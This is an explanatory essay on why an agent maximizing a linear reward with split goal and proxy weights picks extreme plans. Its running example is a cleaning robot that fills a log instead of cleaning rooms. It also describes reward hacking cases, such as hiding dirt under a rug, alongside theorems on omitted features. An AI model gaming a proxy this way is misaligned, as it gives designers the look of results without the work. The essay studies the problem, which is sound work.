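# Why maximizing a learned linear reward with split weights yields extreme rather than mixed behavior

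## Linear rewards, correlated features and split weights

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that scores what the agent has done. Designers sometimes write the reward by hand, but for many tasks a computer learns it from examples, and those examples can be ambiguous. If the thing the designers want always appeared together with something else, the learned reward may give part of the credit to each. There is a simple argument that the agent will usually pursue only one of the two when it can pursue them separately. It will choose whichever earns more reward for the effort, even if the credit was evenly divided.

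A feature is a measurable quantity on which the reward depends, such as the number of rooms a robot has cleaned. The simplest way to combine several features is to multiply each by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the results. For two features g and p this gives

r = w_g g + w_p p

which is a linear reward. Each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount, whether it is the first unit or the hundredth. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) has a small example in which a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen collects 1 + 3 = 4.

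Large systems also use linear rewards. When developers train a language model from human feedback, they usually begin by fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the standard construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A network turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, or features (4,096 of them for the model Mistral 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also describes the last stage of a reward model as typically a single linear layer, and warns that the learned reward can depend on patterns that merely accompany what people were judging. The reward is linear only in the features, which are themselves complicated functions of the text and need not match anything a person would name.

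### A robot that cleans and logs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a designer who notices that a robot's success in cleaning an office is ordinarily proportional to the rate at which it uses bleach. Bleach use is a good measure of cleaning as long as the robot uses bleach only to clean. But a robot rewarded for each litre it used could increase its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

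Suppose a robot cleans rooms and keeps a log. Let g be the number of rooms it cleans and p the number of rooms the log lists as clean. The designers want clean rooms and don't value the log itself, so g is the goal feature and p is a proxy feature, meaning one that always accompanied the goal in training. During training, when a learning algorithm sets the weights from examples, software adds a log entry whenever the robot finishes a room, so g = p in every example.

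During deployment, when the robot acts on the reward it has learned, cleaning and logging become separate actions. Cleaning a room takes 3 units of effort and adds nothing to the log, while adding a log entry takes 1 unit, whatever the state of the room. The robot has 12 units of effort available. It could clean four rooms and add no entries, add twelve entries and clean no rooms, or do some of both.

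Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a similar robot. It moves about a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, and it can either carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so it scores both methods alike. Osei first wrote two policies (rules for choosing actions) by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid the dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and the one that used the bin averaged 23.9, but the first disposed of no dirt, while the second disposed of 3.6 patches on average. Osei then trained a network on the sensor score alone, on one fixed layout, and its final policy also delivered nothing to the bin. This is not very surprising, because that reward put all of its weight on appearances. The outcome is less obvious when the weight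 is split, so that real cleaning is rewarded too.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including a game-playing agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally that two versions of a model can do equally well on the training data but differ on new data, and that which one training produces depends on the learning method's biases and on chance.

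### Why the data leave the split open

Suppose that in training the designers give the robot a score of 1 for each room it cleans. A learned reward fits the examples perfectly if w_g g + w_p p = g in all of them. Since p = g throughout, the left side is (w_g + w_p) g, and the condition becomes

w_g + w_p = 1

The data impose no other condition on the weights. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all reproduce every score exactly, and so do pairs with a negative weight, such as (−0.25, 1.25). Another thousand rooms would not narrow the choice, because each would give the same equation.

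The two features are linearly dependent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a linear reward can be recovered from demonstrations if the features are linearly independent. This means that no combination of them equals zero in every situation, except the one with all weights zero. The features here violate that assumption because g − p equals zero throughout training, so adding 0.3 to one weight and subtracting 0.3 from the other does not change the fit.

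Asking people to compare plans instead of scoring them does not help separate w_g from w_p. If one plan cleans three rooms and another cleans two, their rewards differ by (w_g + w_p)(3 − 2), which contains only the sum of the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only the directions in the weights that change the difference between two rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed several common sources of data and found that many reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data.

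In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a simulated robot that has two terrain sensors. The sensors agree on every square of the training map. The test map contains lava, which one sensor reads as grass and the other as the robot's target. A reward based on either sensor fits the training map equally well, so the researchers have the robot treat the weights as uncertain.

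Perfect correlation is the extreme case, and a real log would occasionally miss a room. Those few exceptions would in principle settle the weights, though noise in the scores could easily obscure them. Even a measured correlation is evidence only about the situations in which it was measured. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition under which the proxy tracks the true reward in situations a reference policy reaches, but may diverge from it without limit in others. For the cleaning robot, those other situations include every one in which it logs a dirty room.

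### How a learning rule divides the weight

Since the data do not choose between the pairs, the learning rule has to. A common rule takes, out of all the weights that fit, the pair with the smallest sum of squares, w_g² + w_p². To find it, write w_g = ½ + d and w_p = ½ − d, which keeps the sum at 1 for any d. Then

w_g² + w_p² = (½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d²

and this is smallest at d = 0. The rule gives each feature a weight of 0.5. These are split weights: the credit for one training signal, divided between goal and proxy.

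| w_g | w_p | Reward for one cleaned and logged room | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.625 | 1.5 |

Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) teach statistics students the same calculation in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, using weights that sum to 4. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, also favors small squares, because it adds a penalty on the squared weights to the error it minimizes. Hastie (2020) notes in *Ridge Regularization* that this method gives identical variables identical coefficients.

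The even split can also appear without any explicit penalty. Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that reduces the error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that for a linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each adjustment is proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the feature's value. The robot's two features always have the same value, so their weights always change by the same amount. If each step moves each weight by a fifth of the remaining error on a one-room example, both go from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.32, then to 0.392, and on towards 0.5. If they had started at 0.3 and 0, the gap of 0.3 would have remained, and they would have ended at 0.65 and 0.35.

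All this assumes that the log counts in the same units as the cleaning. Suppose instead that it awards k points per room, so that p = kg in training. The weights now fit if w_g + k w_p = 1. Each nudge to the proxy's weight is k times as large as the nudge to the goal's, so from a start at zero w_p = k w_g, and solving the two equations gives

(w_g, w_p) = (1, k) / (1 + k²)

At k = 2 the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. A cleaned and logged room then earns 0.2 × 1 for the cleaning and 0.4 × 2 for the log, so the log, which is the proxy, supplies 80% of the training reward. At k = 10 it supplies about 99%, even though only the units in the log have changed. A feature with large values can supply a given amount of reward through a small weight, so a rule that selects small weights favors it. The log supplies k² times as much of the training reward as the cleaning does.

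Neural networks have no single parameter k, but they learn some features more easily than others, which has much the same effect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained each agent to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They model the value an agent places on an object as a weighted sum of the object's features, and give each feature a saliency that governs how quickly it gains value in training. If one feature has twice the saliency of another, both start at zero, and learning about one does not affect the other, their formula assigns the more salient feature four fifths of the value, exactly as at k = 2. In their agents, shape tended to count for more than color. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that in linear neural networks, the features learned fastest also contribute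 more to the trained network's output, and that these tend to be shortcuts, cues that are easy to use but less reliable than the ones the designers intended.

Other learning rules may not split the weight at all. The lasso, another standard method, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. As the last column of the table shows, this sum is the same for every division between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty doesn't favor any of them, and Kempe and Rosenberg describe the resulting division as arbitrary. Once one feature has the larger scale, the lasso puts all the weight on that feature. At k = 2, a weight of 0.5 on the log alone and a weight of 1 on cleaning alone both fit the data, but the first has half the penalty. Something similar can happen without an explicit penalty. For networks in which each effective weight is built from products of several parameters, *Implicit Bias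 of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) connects the end point of gradient descent to minimizing a sum of absolute values in which each weight has its own multiplier. If the multipliers for g and p differ, the minimum puts all the weight on one of them.

So training can produce split weights but doesn't have to. The even split of 0.5 and 0.5 is still the natural case to study, because it seems to give the goal a fair chance of influencing behavior.

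### Half the weight, half the effort?

A robot that maximizes this reward doesn't divide its effort in proportion to those weights. If it did, half the weight on cleaning would mean 6 units of effort on two rooms and the other 6 on six log entries, and the designers would get two clean rooms instead of four. With 90% of the weight on the goal, they would lose only a tenth of the cleaning, and the damage from an error in the weights would be proportional to the size of the error.

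"Some of both" can mean several things. The robot might clean two rooms and write six entries in a single shift, which is mixing within one outcome. It might alternate, spending one whole shift on cleaning and the next on the log. Or it might toss a coin before each shift to decide which job to do. All three average two rooms and six entries per shift, but if the robot alternates or randomizes, each shift produces either four clean rooms or none. The term "mixed behavior" covers all three, and an argument that rules out one does not automatically rule out the others.

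Expecting the robot to split its effort in proportion to the weights assumes that weights determine effort as well as reward. A weight of 0.5 on cleaning sets how much reward one more cleaned room brings. The argument is about whether it also sets the share of effort the robot spends on cleaning when it maximizes total reward.

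## Why the best plan pursues one feature, and when it does not

Each unit of a feature takes the robot some effort to produce. A room takes 3 units of effort to clean and a log entry takes 1, and both features have a weight of 0.5. Suppose the robot's plan includes some cleaning. If it moves one unit of effort from cleaning to the log, it loses a third of a room, worth about 0.17, and gains a whole log entry, worth 0.5, so the reward rises by about 0.33.

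In general, if a room costs c_g units of effort and an entry costs c_p, moving one unit of effort from cleaning to logging changes the reward by

w_p/c_p − w_g/c_g

The amounts g and p do not appear in this expression, so the gain is the same whether the robot was planning to clean four rooms or half a room. If the move is worth making once, it is worth repeating until no cleaning is left in the plan. The best plan is therefore to log twelve rooms and clean none.

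This is an exchange argument, which starts from an arbitrary plan and improves it by small swaps until no swap helps. The ratio w/c is the reward from a feature per unit of effort, and the whole budget goes to the feature with the highest ratio. Here the ratio is 0.17 for cleaning and 0.5 for logging, so it all goes to logging.

If the robot can only clean whole rooms, it can trade one room for three entries. The table lists the plans it can reach through such trades, with the reward each earns under three pairs of weights.

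| Rooms cleaned | Entries added | Reward at 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward at 0.75 and 0.25 | Reward at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, every trade of one room for three entries adds 1 to the reward. With weights of 0.8 on cleaning and 0.2 on logging, cleaning returns 0.27 and logging returns 0.2, so every such trade loses 0.2. The robot then does best to clean four rooms and log no entries. The even split of two rooms and six entries is not the only best plan in any column.

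Spreading the two jobs over time does not help either. A robot with equal weights that cleans on one shift and logs on the next earns 2 and 6, an average of 4. A robot that tosses a coin before each shift has the same average. Either robot would earn 6 every shift by only logging. All this assumes the robot finds the best plan. A robot that picked at random among fairly good plans would often do some of both jobs.

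### The switch point

The robot cleans when w_g/c_g is greater than w_p/c_p, or equivalently when

w_g/w_p > c_g/c_p

The right side is 3 in the example, so if the weights sum to 1, the robot cleans when w_g is above 0.75 and logs when it is below. On either side of that point, the exact weight doesn't change what the robot does. It logs twelve rooms whether the weight on cleaning is 0.1 or 0.7, so someone who only watched it work could not tell these two rewards apart. Between 0.74 and 0.76, the number of clean rooms jumps from none to four. A small error in the weights therefore usually does no harm, but one that moves w_g from above 0.75 to below it leaves no rooms cleaned.

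The effort each task takes matters as much as its weight. Suppose the building's managers introduce a longer form, so that each entry takes 4 units of effort. The return on logging falls to 0.125, below the 0.17 for cleaning, and the robot with equal weights now cleans four rooms, although its reward has not changed. Someone who tested the robot in this building would have reason to think it had learned the right goal, but it would clean nothing in a building with the shorter form.

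At a ratio of exactly 3, both returns are 0.25 and every plan that uses the whole budget earns 3, as the middle reward column of the table shows. The robot might then do some of each, but only because it has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Such ties are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, proved that with two objectives there are at most countably many weight ratios at which two best plans can produce different outcomes. These ratios could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a ratio drawn at random from a continuous range would almost certainly miss them all. For the cleaning robot, the only such ratio between two positive weights is 3. Their result holds for a set of available outcomes of any shape. It shows that the weights nearly always determine which outcome is best, but not that the best outcome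 is extreme.

### Many features, and more than one budget

The exchange argument works the same way for any number of features. If the robot puts effort into a feature that does not have the highest return, it can increase its reward by moving that effort to the feature that does. Unless features tie for the highest return, the best plan puts all the effort into one feature.

Adding proxies therefore makes the robot less likely to pursue the goal. Suppose that in training the robot also sounded a chime after each room. Cleaning, logging and chiming always occurred together, so a learning rule that prefers small squared weights gives each a third of the weight. If a chime takes a quarter of a unit of effort, its return per unit of effort is 1.33, compared with 0.33 for logging and 0.11 for cleaning. The robot spends its shift sounding 48 chimes. When the weights are equal, the best plan pursues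 the feature that takes the least effort, so the robot would clean only if cleaning took less effort than every feature that accompanied it in training.

A theorem in linear programming, the study of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, covers all of these cases. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an optimization course at MIT, gives a version for any region with flat sides that does not contain an entire straight line. Either the objective can improve without limit, or at least one corner of the region is optimal. The cleaning robot's plans satisfy 3g + p ≤ 12, g ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0. On a graph, they fill a triangle whose corners are four cleaned rooms, twelve entries, and doing nothing. The robot's budget prevents unlimited improvement, so at least one of these corners is optimal. In a tie, other points are also optimal, but none is better than the best corner.

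A corner can have more than one feature above zero if there is more than one budget. At a corner of a region with n features, at least n of the constraints hold exactly. With only one budget, at least n − 1 of those must be constraints that keep a feature from going below zero. The features they apply to are therefore at zero, and at most one feature is above it. With two budgets, as few as n − 2 features may be at zero, so two can be above it.

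Suppose the robot also has a battery with 9 units of charge, and that cleaning a room uses 1 unit while sending an entry by radio uses 2. The triangle then loses one corner and gains two. The robot can clean four rooms, clean three rooms and send three entries, or send only four and a half entries. With equal weights these plans earn 2, 3 and 2.25, so the robot cleans three rooms and sends three entries. This plan mixes the two features, but the proportions come from the two budgets and don't track the weights. The robot would choose the same plan at any weight on cleaning between a third and three quarters, and would jump to a different corner outside that range.

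### How much cleaning the robot can give up

The weights do not determine how the robot divides its effort, but they do limit how much of the goal it will sacrifice. Let (g*, p*) be the plan the robot chooses and (g, p) any other plan it could have carried out, such as the one the designers would have picked. Since the robot maximizes its reward,

w_g g* + w_p p* ≥ w_g g + w_p p

If w_g is positive, rearranging gives

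g − g* ≤ (w_p/w_g)(p* − p)

The goal's loss is at most w_p/w_g times the proxy's gain. In the example, the designers would have picked four rooms and no entries, but the robot chooses no rooms and twelve entries. The loss is 4, well below the limit of 1 × 12 = 12. When w_p/w_g is a third, the two plans tie and the limit is 12/3 = 4. The robot may still choose the entries and lose four rooms, so no smaller limit would be correct in general.

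This limit is only useful if the proxy can't grow very much. If an entry took a hundredth of a unit of effort, the robot could write 1,200 of them, and a limit of 1,200 lost rooms would be too high to be useful. If the designers could make sure that the log never gained more than two extra entries, then with equal weights they could lose at most two rooms. They wouldn't need to know how much effort anything took, because the derivation doesn't use those amounts. It also doesn't require a straight frontier, the set of outcomes in which the robot can't increase one feature without reducing the other. It requires only a linear reward and a robot that maximizes it.

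This protection also requires some weight on the goal. As w_g approaches zero, w_p/w_g grows without limit, and a reward that omits cleaning provides no protection.

### When the rate of exchange changes

In the exchange argument, every room takes the same effort to clean, and every log entry takes the same effort to make. In real work, the effort often changes along the way. A robot might clean the easiest rooms first and then have to move furniture to clean the rest, and it might have to search harder for each new room to log.

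Suppose that the robot's plans have to satisfy

9g² + p² ≤ 144

It can still clean four rooms or add twelve entries if it does only one job. But each job becomes more expensive the more of it the robot does. At g rooms, a little more cleaning costs 18g per room, and at p entries, a little more logging costs 2p per entry (these are the derivatives of the two terms). The robot should keep moving effort towards the job with the higher return until the two returns are equal. With equal weights this happens when

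0.5/(18g) = 0.5/(2p)

so p = 9g. Putting this into the constraint gives 90g² = 144, and the robot cleans about 1.26 rooms and adds about 11.4 entries. Its reward is 6.32, compared with 6 for logging alone.

The same linear reward now produces mixed behavior within a single outcome, but the mixture is lopsided. Although cleaning has half the weight, it uses only 9g² = 14.4 of the 144 available units, a tenth of the budget. The number of clean rooms also changes smoothly with the weights, from 2.75 at a cleaning weight of 0.74 to 2.90 at 0.76. On the straight frontier, it jumped from zero to four between those weights.

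When each additional unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last, the best plan is not always mixed. In the formula above, the first small amount of cleaning uses almost none of the budget, so the robot always does some. Suppose instead that each room uses 3 units and p log entries use p + p²/3, with a budget of 12 as before. The first entry uses much less than a room, but after three entries the rate reaches 3 units per entry, the same as for a room. With equal weights, the robot stops logging there, having used 6 units, and cleans two rooms with the other 6. If p entries use p + p²/24, the rate rises more slowly. The robot could log about 8.8 entries with its whole budget, and even the last would use only about 1.7 units per entry. It therefore never cleans, although the frontier is curved. The best plan is mixed only if the proxy's return per unit falls to the goal's before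 the budget runs out.

Some frontiers bend inward instead. If the robot needs 3 units of effort to change jobs, a shift with only one job is unaffected, but a mixed shift has only 9 units left for useful work. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a shift of pure cleaning and a shift of pure logging each earn 3, while every mixed shift earns 2.25. So even when the two jobs tie, the robot would not mix them within a shift, though it could alternate between whole shifts without losing any reward. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that varying the weights in a weighted sum can reach every point on a frontier that bulges outward, but only the two ends of one that bends inward.

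Cleaning might also continue to produce log entries. If the training software still runs after deployment, 3 units of effort produce both a clean room and an entry, together worth w_g + w_p. The robot cleans if (w_g + w_p)/3 is greater than w_p, which simplifies to

w_g/w_p > 2

If cleaning a room also adds a log entry, the robot switches from logging to cleaning when the cleaning weight is twice the logging weight, rather than three times. With weights of 0.7 for cleaning and 0.3 for logging, it would log twelve rooms if the two jobs were separate, but clean four if cleaning also added entries. With equal weights, it logs in both cases. The link between goal and proxy makes the robot more likely to clean, as intended, but the switch is just as sudden.

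| Weight on cleaning | Clean rooms, constant costs | Clean rooms, cleaning also logs | Clean rooms, 9g² + p² ≤ 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 2.46 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 0.76 | 4 | 4 | 2.90 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 3.79 |

In all these examples, the reward is linear and only the costs differ. A reward that levels off as a feature grows can also produce a mixture.

### Features the reward leaves out

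Split weights give the goal some reward, but designers may also leave something they value out of the reward entirely, often because they can't measure it. Economists have long studied the same problem in human workplaces. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the basic result that agents distort their effort toward measurable tasks.

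*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general model of a reward with missing features. The world has L attributes that people value, and their true utility increases with each one. A state s of the world is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures resource use and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower limit b_i. A robot starts from some state and gradually changes the world to increase a proxy utility, which depends on only some of the attributes.

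In their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its limit. The robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy utility, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy utility, so the robot could not have been at its best state.

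The theorem allows curved costs, which kept some cleaning in the robot's plan above. That happened because even a little cleaning brought some reward, and its cost was low enough to make it worthwhile when the robot was doing hardly any. An omitted attribute brings no reward, however low its cost, so the robot never has a reason to stop taking resources away from it. Attributes in the proxy can share the resources if their costs rise, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that they will.

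Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy because they find these easier to measure than well-being.

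The best state for the users and designers has all four attributes at 5, for a true utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the state that maximizes the proxy has revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. Proxy utility and true utility are then both 14.1. The system mixes the two attributes in its reward evenly because they have equal weights and equal, rising costs.

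When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted true utility over the course of the optimization, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i)

This is the gain in true utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase takes. Unlike the earlier return per unit of effort, it uses the true utility and is measured at a particular state. In the recommender it equals 1/(2s_i), so it falls as the attribute grows.

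Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total true utility of 18. An extra unit of resources adds about 0.17 to true utility if it goes to revenue and 0.08 if it goes to diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue at first raises true utility. But an extra unit adds less to revenue as revenue grows, and more to diversity as diversity shrinks. When diversity is down to 1 and revenue is near 7, a unit of resources would add 0.5 through diversity and only 0.07 through revenue, yet the system is still moving resources to revenue. True utility ends at 14.1, down from 18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left true utility below its starting level.

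Their Theorem 2 concerns how low true utility can fall. Optimizing the proxy will bring true utility to any given level or below it if the lower limit of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for each level u, the set of states that have utility of at least u and satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or reach a state worse than u.

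One sufficient condition requires every attribute's sensitivity to fall towards zero as the attribute grows, along with some technical assumptions about U and C. Falling returns can lead an agent to spread its effort over the features in its reward, as in the cleaning example. Here they also make neglect more harmful, because an omitted attribute is worth the most when little of it is left.

The recommender can't do unlimited damage. The sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive, so the example fits the model's assumptions only if the lower limits are zero or above. With limits of zero, the total ends at 14.1, about 71% of the best possible. That loss is substantial, but the unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires attributes that can become very bad.

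Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, then with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. To reach the best state, people would also have to keep changing the proxy, each time including only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the robot holds the rest constant. Under assumptions about the curvature of U and C, this process ends when all the sensitivities are equal. The cleaning robot with rising costs divided its effort by the same condition, but it used the learned weights instead of the true ones.

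### When neglect makes things worse

Theorem 1 shows that the neglected features fall to their minimum. As the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, to conclude that maximizing the proxy is bad, one also has to show that this minimum is bad, and that does not always follow.

In one of Neth's examples, two features satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximizing the proxy drives x to its minimum, but this does no harm, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and maximizing true utility would do the same. If the proxy were x instead, with lower limits of zero, the result would be x = 5 and y = 0, with a true utility of 5 instead of 10. A corner is harmful only if another corner, or a state that is not a corner, has higher true utility.

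Neth argues that compactness, the condition in Theorem 2, does not identify the harmful cases. It is too weak in one respect because it guarantees a loss only when the lower limit on a feature is low enough, and the actual limit may not be. For example, suppose two features can't go below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x + y as the true utility. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x alone gives a total of about 4.25. Compactness holds whatever the starting point, but this total is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each and a small gain for someone who starts with 2 of each.

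The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level, every state is at least that good, and the set in the theorem extends without limit wherever resource use permits. Yet an agent can still do harm by maximizing a proxy when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by applying an S-shaped function, bounded below and above, to x + y. The order of the states stays the same, so maximizing x is still a mistake, but the set is no longer compact.

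Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true utility has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to any of those states. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are today. In the example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the one with 3 of each. Neth also describes an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more may be worth a small loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers can make up for each having as little significance as possible.

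These conditions describe the problem better than compactness does. But the conclusion follows almost directly from Actual Balance, which already assumes that minimizing a certain feature would be worse than the status quo. The main difficulty is deciding whether that assumption is true in a particular case. A department may have a good idea of how much significance matters, but people who can't list everything they value will find the condition harder to check.

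Theorem 1 also assumes that increasing any attribute always uses resources. Suppose cleaning a room still adds a log entry, and writing an entry by hand takes more than 3 units of effort. Cleaning is then the way to fill the log with the least effort, so a robot rewarded only for entries would clean four rooms. The theorem does not apply here because more cleaning leaves the robot with more effort for the log.

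Neth distinguishes between two losses from maximizing a proxy. One compares the result with the best possible state, the other with the starting state. In the example, the first loss is about 2.4 whether someone starts with 2 or 3 of each feature. The second is 1.75 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but −0.25, a gain, for someone who starts with 2 of each. Finding and maximizing the true utility is worth doing if the effort lowers utility by less than 2.4, even for the person who would have gained from the proxy.

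Neth objects that changing the proxy according to the sensitivities requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility. People use proxies because they can't do that. Neth instead suggests maximizing the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, though Neth admits that even this may be hard to judge, especially if the harm comes late.

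Neth also mentions proxies that include every relevant feature but weight them wrongly, such as x + y in place of a true utility with unequal weights. This is closer to the problem of split weights, since the robot's reward includes cleaning. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the proxy omits nothing, but the exchange argument does. If true utility is x + 2y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the proxy gives every plan that uses all the resources a score of 5, but their true utility ranges from 5 to 10. If a unit of x then takes even slightly fewer resources than a unit of y, the agent puts everything into x and achieves about half the possible true utility.

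When the reward isn't linear, a proxy that takes everything into account can do much worse. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people's values vary but no state is perfect, an error about a single state can be enough for optimization to lead to the worst outcome. A reward that is linear in g and p, with a positive weight on each, can overrate a single bad state in this way only if that state also contains a great deal of p, because the loss in g is at most w_p/w_g times the gain in p.

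## The same argument for policies that act over time

So far the robot has made a single choice about how to divide a fixed budget. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses one action after another, and each action can change what it can do next. The exchange argument still works with time in place of effort.

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent earns a reward R(s, a) when it takes action a in state s. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less. The results below assume finitely many states and actions.

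A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expected total reward, J, is then

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

with one term for every pair of state and action. This has the same form as the linear reward w_g g + w_p p. The occupancies are the amounts, and the rewards are the weights.

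The simplest version of the cleaning robot has only one state. Each unit of effort is a time step, in which the robot cleans a third of a room, adds a log entry or stands idle. Without discounting, its occupancies over a shift are the average numbers of steps it spends on each action, and they add up to 12.

### Why the best policy is at a corner

With more than one state, the agent can't choose its occupancies freely, because it can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. For every state s′,

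Σ_a η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s′, and the right side adds up the ways it can get there. These equations are linear, and no occupancy can be negative, so the possible occupancies form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) states that this polytope consists of the occupancies of the deterministic policies and all weighted averages of them. The proof starts with a randomizing policy and chooses a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes takes. It then subtracts as much of the deterministic policy's occupancy from the randomizing policy's occupancy as possible without making any entry negative. This reduces at least one entry to zero,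 so the remainder, after rescaling, is the occupancy of a policy that randomizes over fewer actions. Repeating this step expresses the original occupancy as a weighted average of the occupancies of deterministic policies.

Since J is linear in the occupancies, some corner is always optimal, as with the budget. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

### Extreme in time, mixed in features

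A corner is extreme in how the agent spends its time, but the agent can still produce a mix of features there. Suppose the robot can also drive a circuit of the building, cleaning a little and logging doors along the way, and that a shift on the circuit yields 3 clean rooms and 10 entries. With equal weights this earns 6.5, compared with 6 for logging alone. The best policy is then to drive the circuit at every step, which is a corner of the occupancy polytope but produces a good deal of both features. If the circuit yielded only 8 entries, it would earn 5.5, and the robot would go back to logging.

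The total of each feature is also linear in the occupancies. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a proof that a linear map turns a polytope into another polytope. The possible combinations of rooms and entries therefore have corners too, and maximizing a linear reward leads to one of them. As concluded earlier, the robot pursues a single feature when these corners lie on the axes, but not when some state or action supplies a lot of both features at once.

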